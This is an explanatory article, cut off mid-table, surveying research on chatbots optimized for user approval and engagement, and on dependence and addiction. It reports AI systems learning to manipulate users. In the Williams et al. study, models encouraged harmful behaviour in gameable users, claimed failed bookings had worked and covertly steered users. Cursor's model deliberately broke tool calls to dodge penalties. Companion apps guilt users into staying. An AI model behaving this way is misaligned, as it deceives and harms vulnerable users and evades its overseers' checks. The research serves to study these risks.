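The forecast could be too pessimistic because people tire of repetition. The kind of clip that held A's attention an hour ago may no longer hold it. A generator can keep producing variations, but it has to learn which ones A still responds to, and each test takes more of A's time.

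Cost is another obstacle. Suppose a 30-second clip costs five cents to generate. If 100,000 people watch it, the cost per view is almost nothing, but a clip for one person has to earn back the five cents from a single viewing. The difference matters less as generation gets cheaper, and it hardly matters for text.

Khraishi and colleagues want governments to act before the evidence is complete, with oversight similar to the controls on addictive substances, particularly for minors. Their proposals include:

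- a label for "Designated Addictive Systems"
- audits and transparency requirements
- friction in the design, such as a pause before the next video
- protections that depend on the user's age
- a research programme and design guidelines that machine learning researchers would develop with public health experts.

The comparison with drugs is least helpful for deciding whether to label a system "addictive". A regulator can test a sample of a drug because every dose is alike, but a generative system produces something different for each user. The regulator would have to examine what the system optimizes and how it responds to many kinds of people. It would also need a threshold for "addictive", which clinicians haven't agreed on even for social media.

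### What products generate so far

Some products already generate content for individual users, but they don't necessarily adapt it to measured responses. Major platforms began introducing AI video tools in 2025. A system that makes a video from a user's typed request forms a closed loop only if it also uses that person's reactions to shape the next video. There is no good public evidence that any service generates a whole video feed this way.

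The clearest measurement comes from advertising. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Bedi and colleagues in which personalizing advertisements with GPT-based language models raised the click-through rate by 30%. A rate of 1%, for example, would have risen to 1.3%. The survey does not specify what the personalized advertisements were compared with, so better writing may account for some of the increase.

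Some games go further and generate content continuously during play. *AI-Native Games* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined 98 candidates and identified 53 public games and prototypes that could not work as they do without generative AI. Most rely on language, for example by letting players question a suspect or persuade a character in their own words. Many still have problems with consistency, delays, cost and giving players a reason to return. The survey classifies how the games work and does not measure whether people play them compulsively. It also excludes ordinary chatbots because they lack the goals and rules of a game, although a chatbot writes every reply for one person, usually after receiving that person's response to the last one.

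## What a chatbot learns when it is trained on its users' approval

Developers can train a chatbot to earn more engagement or approval from its users. If the chatbot can tell users apart, this training can also teach it to treat them differently.

### Engagement training at Chai

An early public example comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model, a second program trained on past conversations to predict how a user will respond to a reply. The chatbot's own settings stayed the same, but it drafted four replies to each message and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

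The company tried several reward models on new users for 30 days and compared them with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the reward model that lengthened them most did the least for retention. Choosing replies that users were likely to rate four stars out of four had no clear effect on conversation length, perhaps because users already gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated.

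Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talk for longer are enjoying themselves, and did not measure whether users were better off.

### Why it pays to treat users differently

Suppose that a chatbot gives advice and users score each answer. Most users give good advice 1 and harmful advice 0. Gameable users prefer harmful advice, giving it 1 and good advice only 0.2. The chatbot's average score then depends on how many users are gameable:

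| Strategy | 2% gameable | 50% gameable |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.984 | 0.60 |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Harmful advice for gameable users only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For example, 0.984 is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.2. Targeting scores highest however small the minority of gameable users is. If *g* is their share, targeting scores 0.8*g* more than good advice for everyone.

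A chatbot that had to treat all users alike would score higher with harmful advice only if more than 56% of them were gameable. If gameable users are a small minority, harmful advice therefore raises the score only if the chatbot can tell them from other users. Even then, the average rises by only 0.016 points when 2% of users are gameable, so a developer who watched only the average would hardly notice the change, even though all the advice given to gameable users would have become harmful.

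### The targeted manipulation study

This arithmetic shows which strategy scores best, but training might never produce it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does by training copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that already had safety training, in four simulated settings.

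| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | Encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking assistance | A user wants to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see the error | Claim that the booking worked, steer the user away from booking, or carry on without mentioning the error |
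| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | Leave out the drawbacks, which made the user more likely to do it |
| Political questions | A user asks a question that reveals their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

Williams and colleagues used AI models instead of human users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 130,000 opening situations. Another copy of Llama played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the action advice setting, where Llama was not realistic enough and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took its place. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to give more replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer like those in the thumbs-down ones, and repeated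 the process with the new version.

At first, every simulated user was gameable. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing.

Real people who ask for help with an addiction often want honest advice, so the researchers next mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Notes that the chatbot had supposedly kept from earlier sessions described gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The simulated raters' instructions also differed between the two kinds of user. In the overspending conversations, for example, gameable users wanted the chatbot to approve of their spending, while the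 others wanted it to tell them to stop.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. The gameable users fared almost as badly as when they made up a larger share. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers argue that the number of examples matters more than their share of the total. A language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. A service that collects a million ratings would still get 20,000 from a 2% minority.

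The researchers also showed a trained model the same user twice, changing only his character traits. The user was a restaurant owner, three days off methamphetamine, who wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told the overdependent version to take it. It suggested exercise and meditation to the version willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

### How the model recognizes gameable users

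Telling a model that a user is gullible nearly tells it whom to target, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues. In one version, gameable users had red possessions in their notes and the others had blue ones. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful at first. Like a recommender system, a chatbot can exploit vulnerable users without a concept of vulnerability, by using any detail that correlates with a favourable response to harmful advice.

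In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could identify gameable users only from what they wrote next. Harmful behaviour appeared in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

In these versions, half the users were gameable, which makes targeting mistakes matter much less. With the earlier example's scores, this imperfect targeting would average 0.80, compared with 0.60 for giving everyone good advice. If only 2% of users were gameable, it would still average 0.80, but good advice for everyone would average 0.984. Training would then favour good advice unless the model became much better at recognizing gameable users.

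In that example, harmful advice earns a higher expected reward only if the user is more than 56% likely to be gameable. Raising the probability from 2% to 56% would take a cue about 61 times as common among gameable users as among others. The written notes provided a cue that strong, so the 2% result doesn't show that a chatbot could identify such a small minority from an ordinary conversation. The researchers used the notes partly to represent what a chatbot might learn about someone over a very long conversation. A chatbot that remembers months of someone's messages may well have a cue that strong.

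### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. They first mixed examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers from public safety datasets into the training material. This helped only slightly in some settings, even when safety data made up 75% of the material.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and removed the harmful ones before training. They tried three versions of the judge: one answered a simple question about harm, one was given a long list of principles, and one rated harm on a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case, and combining versions did not give the sum of their benefits.

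In the therapy and political settings, the judge identified most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. Among the conversations that passed the filter, slightly more encouraging replies got higher ratings, and the model became more encouraging than any example it had trained on. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected nearly every conversation. Removing every clearly harmful example therefore doesn't prevent the behavior if replies slightly closer to it still get higher ratings among the examples that remain.

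In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the trip. Users may never notice this steering, whereas they would discover a false booking claim when the hotel had no reservation for them. The judge often missed the steering too, although its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. It also missed much of the subtle persuasion in the action advice setting.

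### Why standard tests missed the problem

The researchers used public tests to check the trained models for sycophancy and toxicity. In one sycophancy test, the model answers quiz questions with and without a hint about which answer the user believes. Another measures whether the model's feedback on a poem or an argument becomes kinder when the user says they like the piece. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

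Test scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When gameable users made up 2% of users in the therapy setting, the difference from the original model disappeared. Nothing in the test questions indicated that the person asking was gameable, so the model behaved as it did with everyone else. Williams and colleagues expect that adding such a cue would produce much worse scores. More test questions would not reveal how the model treats gameable users if none of them contained the cue.

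Safety data made the tests even more misleading. It improved the scores of models trained in the therapy setting but hardly changed how they treated gameable users, so a developer who relied on the scores would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When the researchers told a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting someone's vulnerability, but a reviewer who looked only for such admissions would have missed most of the harmful cases.

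### How far the results extend

The simulated users are the study's main weakness. The researchers told them what kind of reply to reward, so the results show the effect of training on gameable feedback, but not how many real people would give such feedback. Some settings also made harmful behaviour unusually rewarding. In the action-advice setting, users who went ahead with the harmful action had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. In the booking setting, the chatbot's instructions included the fact that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned it.

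Williams and colleagues respond that the argument holds even if only a small minority of real users give such feedback. They did not test this on people because it would have been expensive and could have harmed someone. The closest human evidence they cite is a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right. More recently, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how conversations about public policy, finance and health changed the beliefs and behaviour of participants in the United States, Britain and India. Neither experiment tested whether a chatbot learns to single out a gameable minority.

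The models were also small. Harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models too, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All the models tested are far weaker than today's leading chatbots. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. The study is therefore about how a chatbot learns to win immediate approval, and doesn't show that it can learn to make someone dependent on it over weeks.

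Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings with 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. The main measure was how much more harmfully a model treated them than everyone else. Eshuijs and colleagues compared this gap with model size using a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

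| Setting | How the model could identify gameable users | Correlation between model size and the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Notes about their character | −0.84 |
| Action advice | How strongly their message seemed to seek approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | How fixed their political views seemed | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer in the therapy setting but targeted users more in the other two. Further tests linked this difference to the chatbot's assigned role, such as therapist or general assistant, and to whether it had to infer which users were gameable. Real chatbots usually have to infer this, so the therapy result gives little reason to expect larger models to be safer in practice.

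In the therapy setting, the larger models also earned high scores from gameable users with replies that were much less harmful. Simulated users responded to tone and personal detail as well as to encouragement, so a reply could please them without endorsing what they planned to do. This weakens the incentive to target gameable users in the earlier example. If a warmer version of good advice earned 0.9 from them instead of 0.2, targeting a 2% minority would gain only 0.002 points, an eighth as much as before.

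The training method also affects whether a chatbot learns to write harmful replies. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to the same message and learn from the differences in their scores. If a safety-trained model almost never writes a harmful reply, this method can seldom reinforce one. Williams and colleagues instead picked the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations from a large pool, so a rare harmful reply with a high score could still enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues found that training on replies the model had not written itself bypassed this protection.

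Most existing safety tests again failed to predict which models would learn to target users. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted the outcome well in the action advice setting. The new study did not retest the finding about a 2% minority, because half the users were gameable throughout.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tested approval training on the public. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, each version of the chatbot answered at least a million messages:

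| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (baseline) | None (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A chatbot trained on users' heart reactions learned to say goodbye, sometimes before the user had finished, because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on approval can therefore shorten conversations, whereas Chai's training lengthened them.

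Users give hearts to about one in 1,000 replies, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also tended to give appropriate refusals lower scores, and the safety score fell somewhat. Han and colleagues did not examine whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently from others.

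*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor updates its model as often as every five hours, based on how programmers respond to its work. Cursor found that the model had learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training originally discarded any example in which the model used a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to escape the penalty by deliberately making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The company corrected the reward in both cases.

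Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks less likely to succeed, because real users are trying to get something done and will object. This is reasonable for programming, where users can often see whether the code works, but less reassuring for advice, since someone who wanted to hear that a risky purchase was sensible may be pleased with that answer for weeks.

Chai's app may be a more serious case. In 2023 a man died by suicide after talking to one of its chatbots, and his widow blamed the conversations. Williams and colleagues write that the chatbot's messages in published screenshots resemble messages from their experiments and could have resulted from training the chatbot to increase engagement. They have no direct evidence of this, and a chatbot without such training might have produced the same messages.

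### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

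OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and introduced newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thinks the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also found that memory of a user sometimes increased sycophancy, but it has no evidence that memory does so in general. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

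Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how an extra signal can have this effect. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a simple case of their model, every reply either agrees with a user's false belief or corrects it, and all replies of the same kind earn the same reward. Then:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

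The reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how hard the training pushes towards higher rewards. Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.25, and β is 2. If the main signal favours correction by 0.3 points, training lowers the rate of agreement to 12%. Adding a ratings signal that favours agreement by 0.8 points makes the combined gap +0.5, and the same training then raises the rate to 40%. Doubling β to 4 raises it to 65%.

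These figures are invented, but Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on a range of models and datasets. Rewards that favoured agreement over correction were common, and they predicted which way the model's behaviour would shift. The formula also fits the protection that Eshuijs and colleagues describe, since training would have very little agreement to multiply in a model that almost never agreed with false beliefs before training.

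OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The new model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had realised that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The company later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

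In this incident, a leading developer used approval as a reward and released a worse model partly because users approved of it. OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, and it does not suggest that the model singled out gameable users. The sycophancy was widespread enough for the company to recognize it within two days. If the model had flattered only 2% of users, the average ratings would have barely changed, and most users would have had nothing to report.

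## Which users become dependent on chatbots

Studies of real people offer some evidence about who comes to depend on chatbots and what keeps people talking after they meant to stop. They have not shown that any commercial chatbot singles out gameable users the way the model in the simulated training study did.

### Severe cases in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated each one on several scales from "none" to "severe".

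Sharma and colleagues rated three risks: that the chatbot would distort the user's view of reality, replace their moral judgement, or take over personal decisions and actions. They call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether harm followed. They also rated four conditions that might increase the risk: treating the chatbot as an authority, being emotionally attached to it, relying on it to get through the day, and being vulnerable, for example because of isolation or a mental health crisis.

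Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe distortion of reality, such as confirming a delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe distortion of reality and over 300,000 with severe vulnerability. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

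The risk generally rose with the severity of each of the four conditions, most steadily for reliance and vulnerability. Attachment and treating the chatbot as an authority were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm, such as regret over sending a message the chatbot had written. Some of the most reliant users asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user seemed to have no working support from other people.

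These links don't prove that vulnerable or attached people are easier to influence. The same AI model rated both the condition and the outcome from the same conversation, and a long conversation gives it more chances to detect both. The categories also overlap, since someone who relies on a chatbot for everything has almost by definition handed some decisions to it.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The share was also above the baseline when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below it when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or used its wording and seemed to regret it. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for this kind of harm only when they notice it. However, each rating applied to a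 whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

Training a chatbot on these ratings alone might reinforce the problem. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to choose among replies to 360 difficult prompts, the rate of disempowering replies changed little, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for such replies nor corrected for it.

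### What one conversation can't show

If one in 300 conversations shows severe vulnerability, the share of users affected could be different. Suppose 1,000 people have 30 conversations each, and 100 of the 30,000 conversations show severe vulnerability. Those 100 could come from 100 people who each had one bad night, or from four people who were in crisis 25 times each. A chatbot would need to respond well to a passing crisis in the first case and provide lasting help to a few people in the second. Sharma and colleagues could not distinguish between these cases because they did not link conversations by the same user.

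Single transcripts are also a poor way to detect compulsive use. Someone who opens a chatbot 40 times a day, despite having resolved not to, may ask an ordinary question each time. And transcripts don't show what people did afterwards unless they came back to the same conversation to talk about it. The researchers therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

In OpenAI's study *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations. They also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of these users rarely or never showed a given cue, such as seeking support or expressing affection. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few users showed it in more than half of their conversations.

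For most heavy users, these cues became less frequent or stayed about the same. A small group showed them more and more often, but Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in the users' lives was responsible.

### The four-week trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran an experiment in which they asked adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

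| Random assignment | Average use per day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes |
| Set non-personal topics | 4.92 minutes |
| Set personal topics | 5.12 minutes |
| Any topic | 6.02 minutes |

People who used the engaging voice spent 42% longer with the chatbot than those who used text. But after Fang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. The differences were small. People who used the engaging voice scored an estimated 0.11 points lower than text users on a dependence scale from 1 to 5. After the same adjustment, people who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but slightly less dependent.

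These results are less reliable than the differences in minutes of use because they are adjusted for time. Someone who chats for six minutes a day is typical of the engaging-voice group but unusually keen for the text group, so comparing the two could make text look worse even if it does nothing to create dependence. The high dropout rate could also have distorted the results if different kinds of people left different groups.

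The findings about personal traits and heavy use are correlations. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. The neutral voice's apparent advantage disappeared with heavy use. Heavy users of that voice socialized less and reported more problematic use than heavy users of text.

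Dependence after the first week strongly predicted dependence at the end of the study. People who had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend were also more dependent. But the researchers measured trust only at the end, so higher trust could have been a result of dependence. People who form strong attachments to others, or who avoid their own emotions, were more likely to end up lonely.

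Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender were lonelier and more dependent. The researchers assigned the voice at random, so a causal effect is more plausible here than for the other traits, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

Among heavy users, those who discussed non-personal topics became more dependent than those who could discuss anything, so dependence did not always accompany intimate conversation. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving rather than comfort.

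The trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. The average participant used it for just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for 28 minutes. Participants were on average slightly less lonely at the end, but also less social. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as the time of year.

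### Role-play, companionship and endless questions

Much heavier use appears in Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, who analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people describing their own chatbot use as addictive. They identified three main types:

| Type | Entries | What drew people in | Associated background |
|---|---|---|---|
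| Role-play | 125 | Escape into stories, or contact with favourite characters | Daydreaming that disrupts daily life |
| Companionship | 86 | Intimacy and constant approval | Loneliness |
| Information | 13 | Instant answers to one question after another | None identified |

The other 110 entries had no identified type. The counts don't show how common each type is among chatbot users, because they depend on which forums the researchers searched and who chose to post there.

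Users also seemed to differ in what helped them stop. Role-players often replaced the chatbot with writing, drawing, gaming or another hobby, and 18 of 19 accounts of such substitutes described them as helpful. Spending time with real people helped all four companionship users who mentioned it, but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a standard reminder to call a friend would not help many of the people who need help.

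Shen and colleagues call the types' common feature the "AI Genie": people can get exactly what they ask for with very little effort. One user described a sexual interaction so unusual that they could not have found it elsewhere. But this user already knew what they wanted and typed it in, so the system did not have to discover a hidden weakness.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder for users to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app,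 Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. To measure how its response affected people, they had the chatbot answer each person with one of six replies. People could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
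|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times as much engagement, but even the most effective reply added only 82 seconds on average. The hint kept people writing by making them curious, while several other replies made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

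The tactics did not depend on personalization. The apps used them after four messages on new accounts or in fresh conversations, when they had almost no information about the user. The tactics rely on curiosity and politeness, which most people share. The most engaged users may still encounter them more often, because people were more likely to say goodbye after a long conversation.

The audit doesn't show why the apps behave this way. Chai had trained its chatbots for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Manipulation may also be bad for business in the long run, because in a further experiment the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticize it to others.

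Longer relationships can involve stronger pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman's companion asked her repeatedly each morning whether she really loved him. When a student told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

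Another companion threatened suicide when a user tried to end the relationship. It was playing a character from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have been part of the role. Chen and Hiniker conclude that such systems are designed to keep users from leaving. Their evidence shows what the companions wrote, but not whether a company intended those messages, trained a model to produce them or let it imitate possessive lovers from fiction.

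### Memory and agreement

Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants felt closer to a companion because it remembered details about them. Memory can also make a model more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without this history, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too agreeable.

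A short memory profile of the user increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but having the user's full conversations made that model 25% more agreeable. Neither the profile nor the conversations significantly changed agreement for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, so memory doesn't always increase sycophancy.

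Some of the effect does not depend on the individual user. Even artificial conversations that did not come from the user made Gemini 9% and Llama 15% more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these influences by giving models different conversation histories and profiles that did or did not match an invented user.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether two of the models would slant political explanations towards the user's views. The slant increased by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred those views, so this form of sycophancy does require information about the particular person.

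A chatbot with memory might also agree falsely by claiming to remember something it was never told. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this by including questions about things the user never mentioned. A user who is losing touch with reality could take such a claim as confirmation.

These experiments compare a model with and without personal context. They don't test whether a profile that describes someone as lonely or dependent makes the model more agreeable than a profile of someone more secure. That comparison would show whether ordinary memory features lead to the kind of targeting seen in the simulated training study.

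### The dispute over "addiction"

Critics of the term "AI chatbot addiction" say there is too little evidence that chatbots harm people's lives or ability to function. In response, Shen and colleagues cite symptoms people described on Reddit. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% reported constant preoccupation with chatbots, 32% conflict with other parts of life, and 23% failed attempts to cut down.

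Preoccupation alone is weak evidence of compulsive use, since someone writing a novel may think of little else. Conflict and failed attempts to stop are much stronger evidence. The posts show that some people have serious trouble stopping, but they can't show how many, or whether a clinician would call it an addiction.

The choice of word also affects who gets the blame. The Claims Journal article compares AI companies to tobacco firms that knew their product was addictive and denied it. It argues that technology companies should bear the most responsibility because they control the products and the data.

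Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, also hold companies responsible, but they object to explanations that place the problem in users' psychology. They interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions, who described unsolicited content, emotional dependence and safety features that made them feel stigmatized. Eom and colleagues argue that companies control the relationship while users bear the consequences when it changes. For example, users grieved when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023. Their distress followed a company's decision to change the product, though a clinician might see it as withdrawal.

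Product design and individual susceptibility can both matter. The farewell audit found large differences between apps, and Phang and colleagues found large differences between users of the same app.

### What lonely users gain

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming replies and found them supportive. Others reported that constant agreement worsened their health anxiety or made them emotionally dependent.

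Participants in the other studies described similar benefits. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study felt lonely while travelling until her AI companion recommended a restaurant and pretended to have eaten there. An autistic participant said that talking about family problems with his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A Reddit user in Shen and colleagues' study said a chatbot had helped them work through trauma and seek medical care.

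These are personal accounts, and people who feel better after a conversation may still become more isolated over the following months. But removing all warmth from chatbots could take support away from people who have little else. De Freitas and colleagues' audit suggests that chatbots can be warm without pressuring users to stay. Flourish, which offers emotional support, let the simulated user leave without manipulation all 200 times.

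## Whether optimization finds personal weaknesses or shared ones

Some results so far suggest that optimization finds appeals that work on almost everyone. A chatbot that Meta trained on heart reactions learned to say goodbye, and a companion that knew almost nothing about its users kept them talking by hinting that it had one more thing to tell them. Other results suggest that optimization finds personal weaknesses. In one simulation, a chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in the gameable 2% of its users.

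One hypothesis is that personalized optimizers converge on weaknesses specific to each person. As the system improved, two users would see less of the same material, and a company that gave up personal data would lose much of its influence over them. The other hypothesis is that optimizers converge on a few appeals that work on nearly everyone, so users would see increasingly similar material and personal data would add little. Optimizers could also converge on weaknesses shared by groups of similar people.

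### Splitting a recommender's reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, separated the two kinds of appeal inside a reward. Their recommender is a small language model that reads a shopper's history on Amazon and writes the code of a product to recommend. They first trained it to predict the next product in real histories. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using scores from a conventional recommender that estimates how well each product suits each user. Each score has two parts:

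score = the product's average score across users + this user's departure from that average

These two parts of the score correspond to shared and personal appeal, although the scores predict purchases, not how hard a product is to resist. Li and colleagues trained copies of the model on the full score and on each part alone, then counted how many different products each copy ranked first for at least one user. The tests covered 15,750 users for beauty products and 19,679 for sports products.

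| Reward | Beauty products ranked first | Sports products ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 840 |
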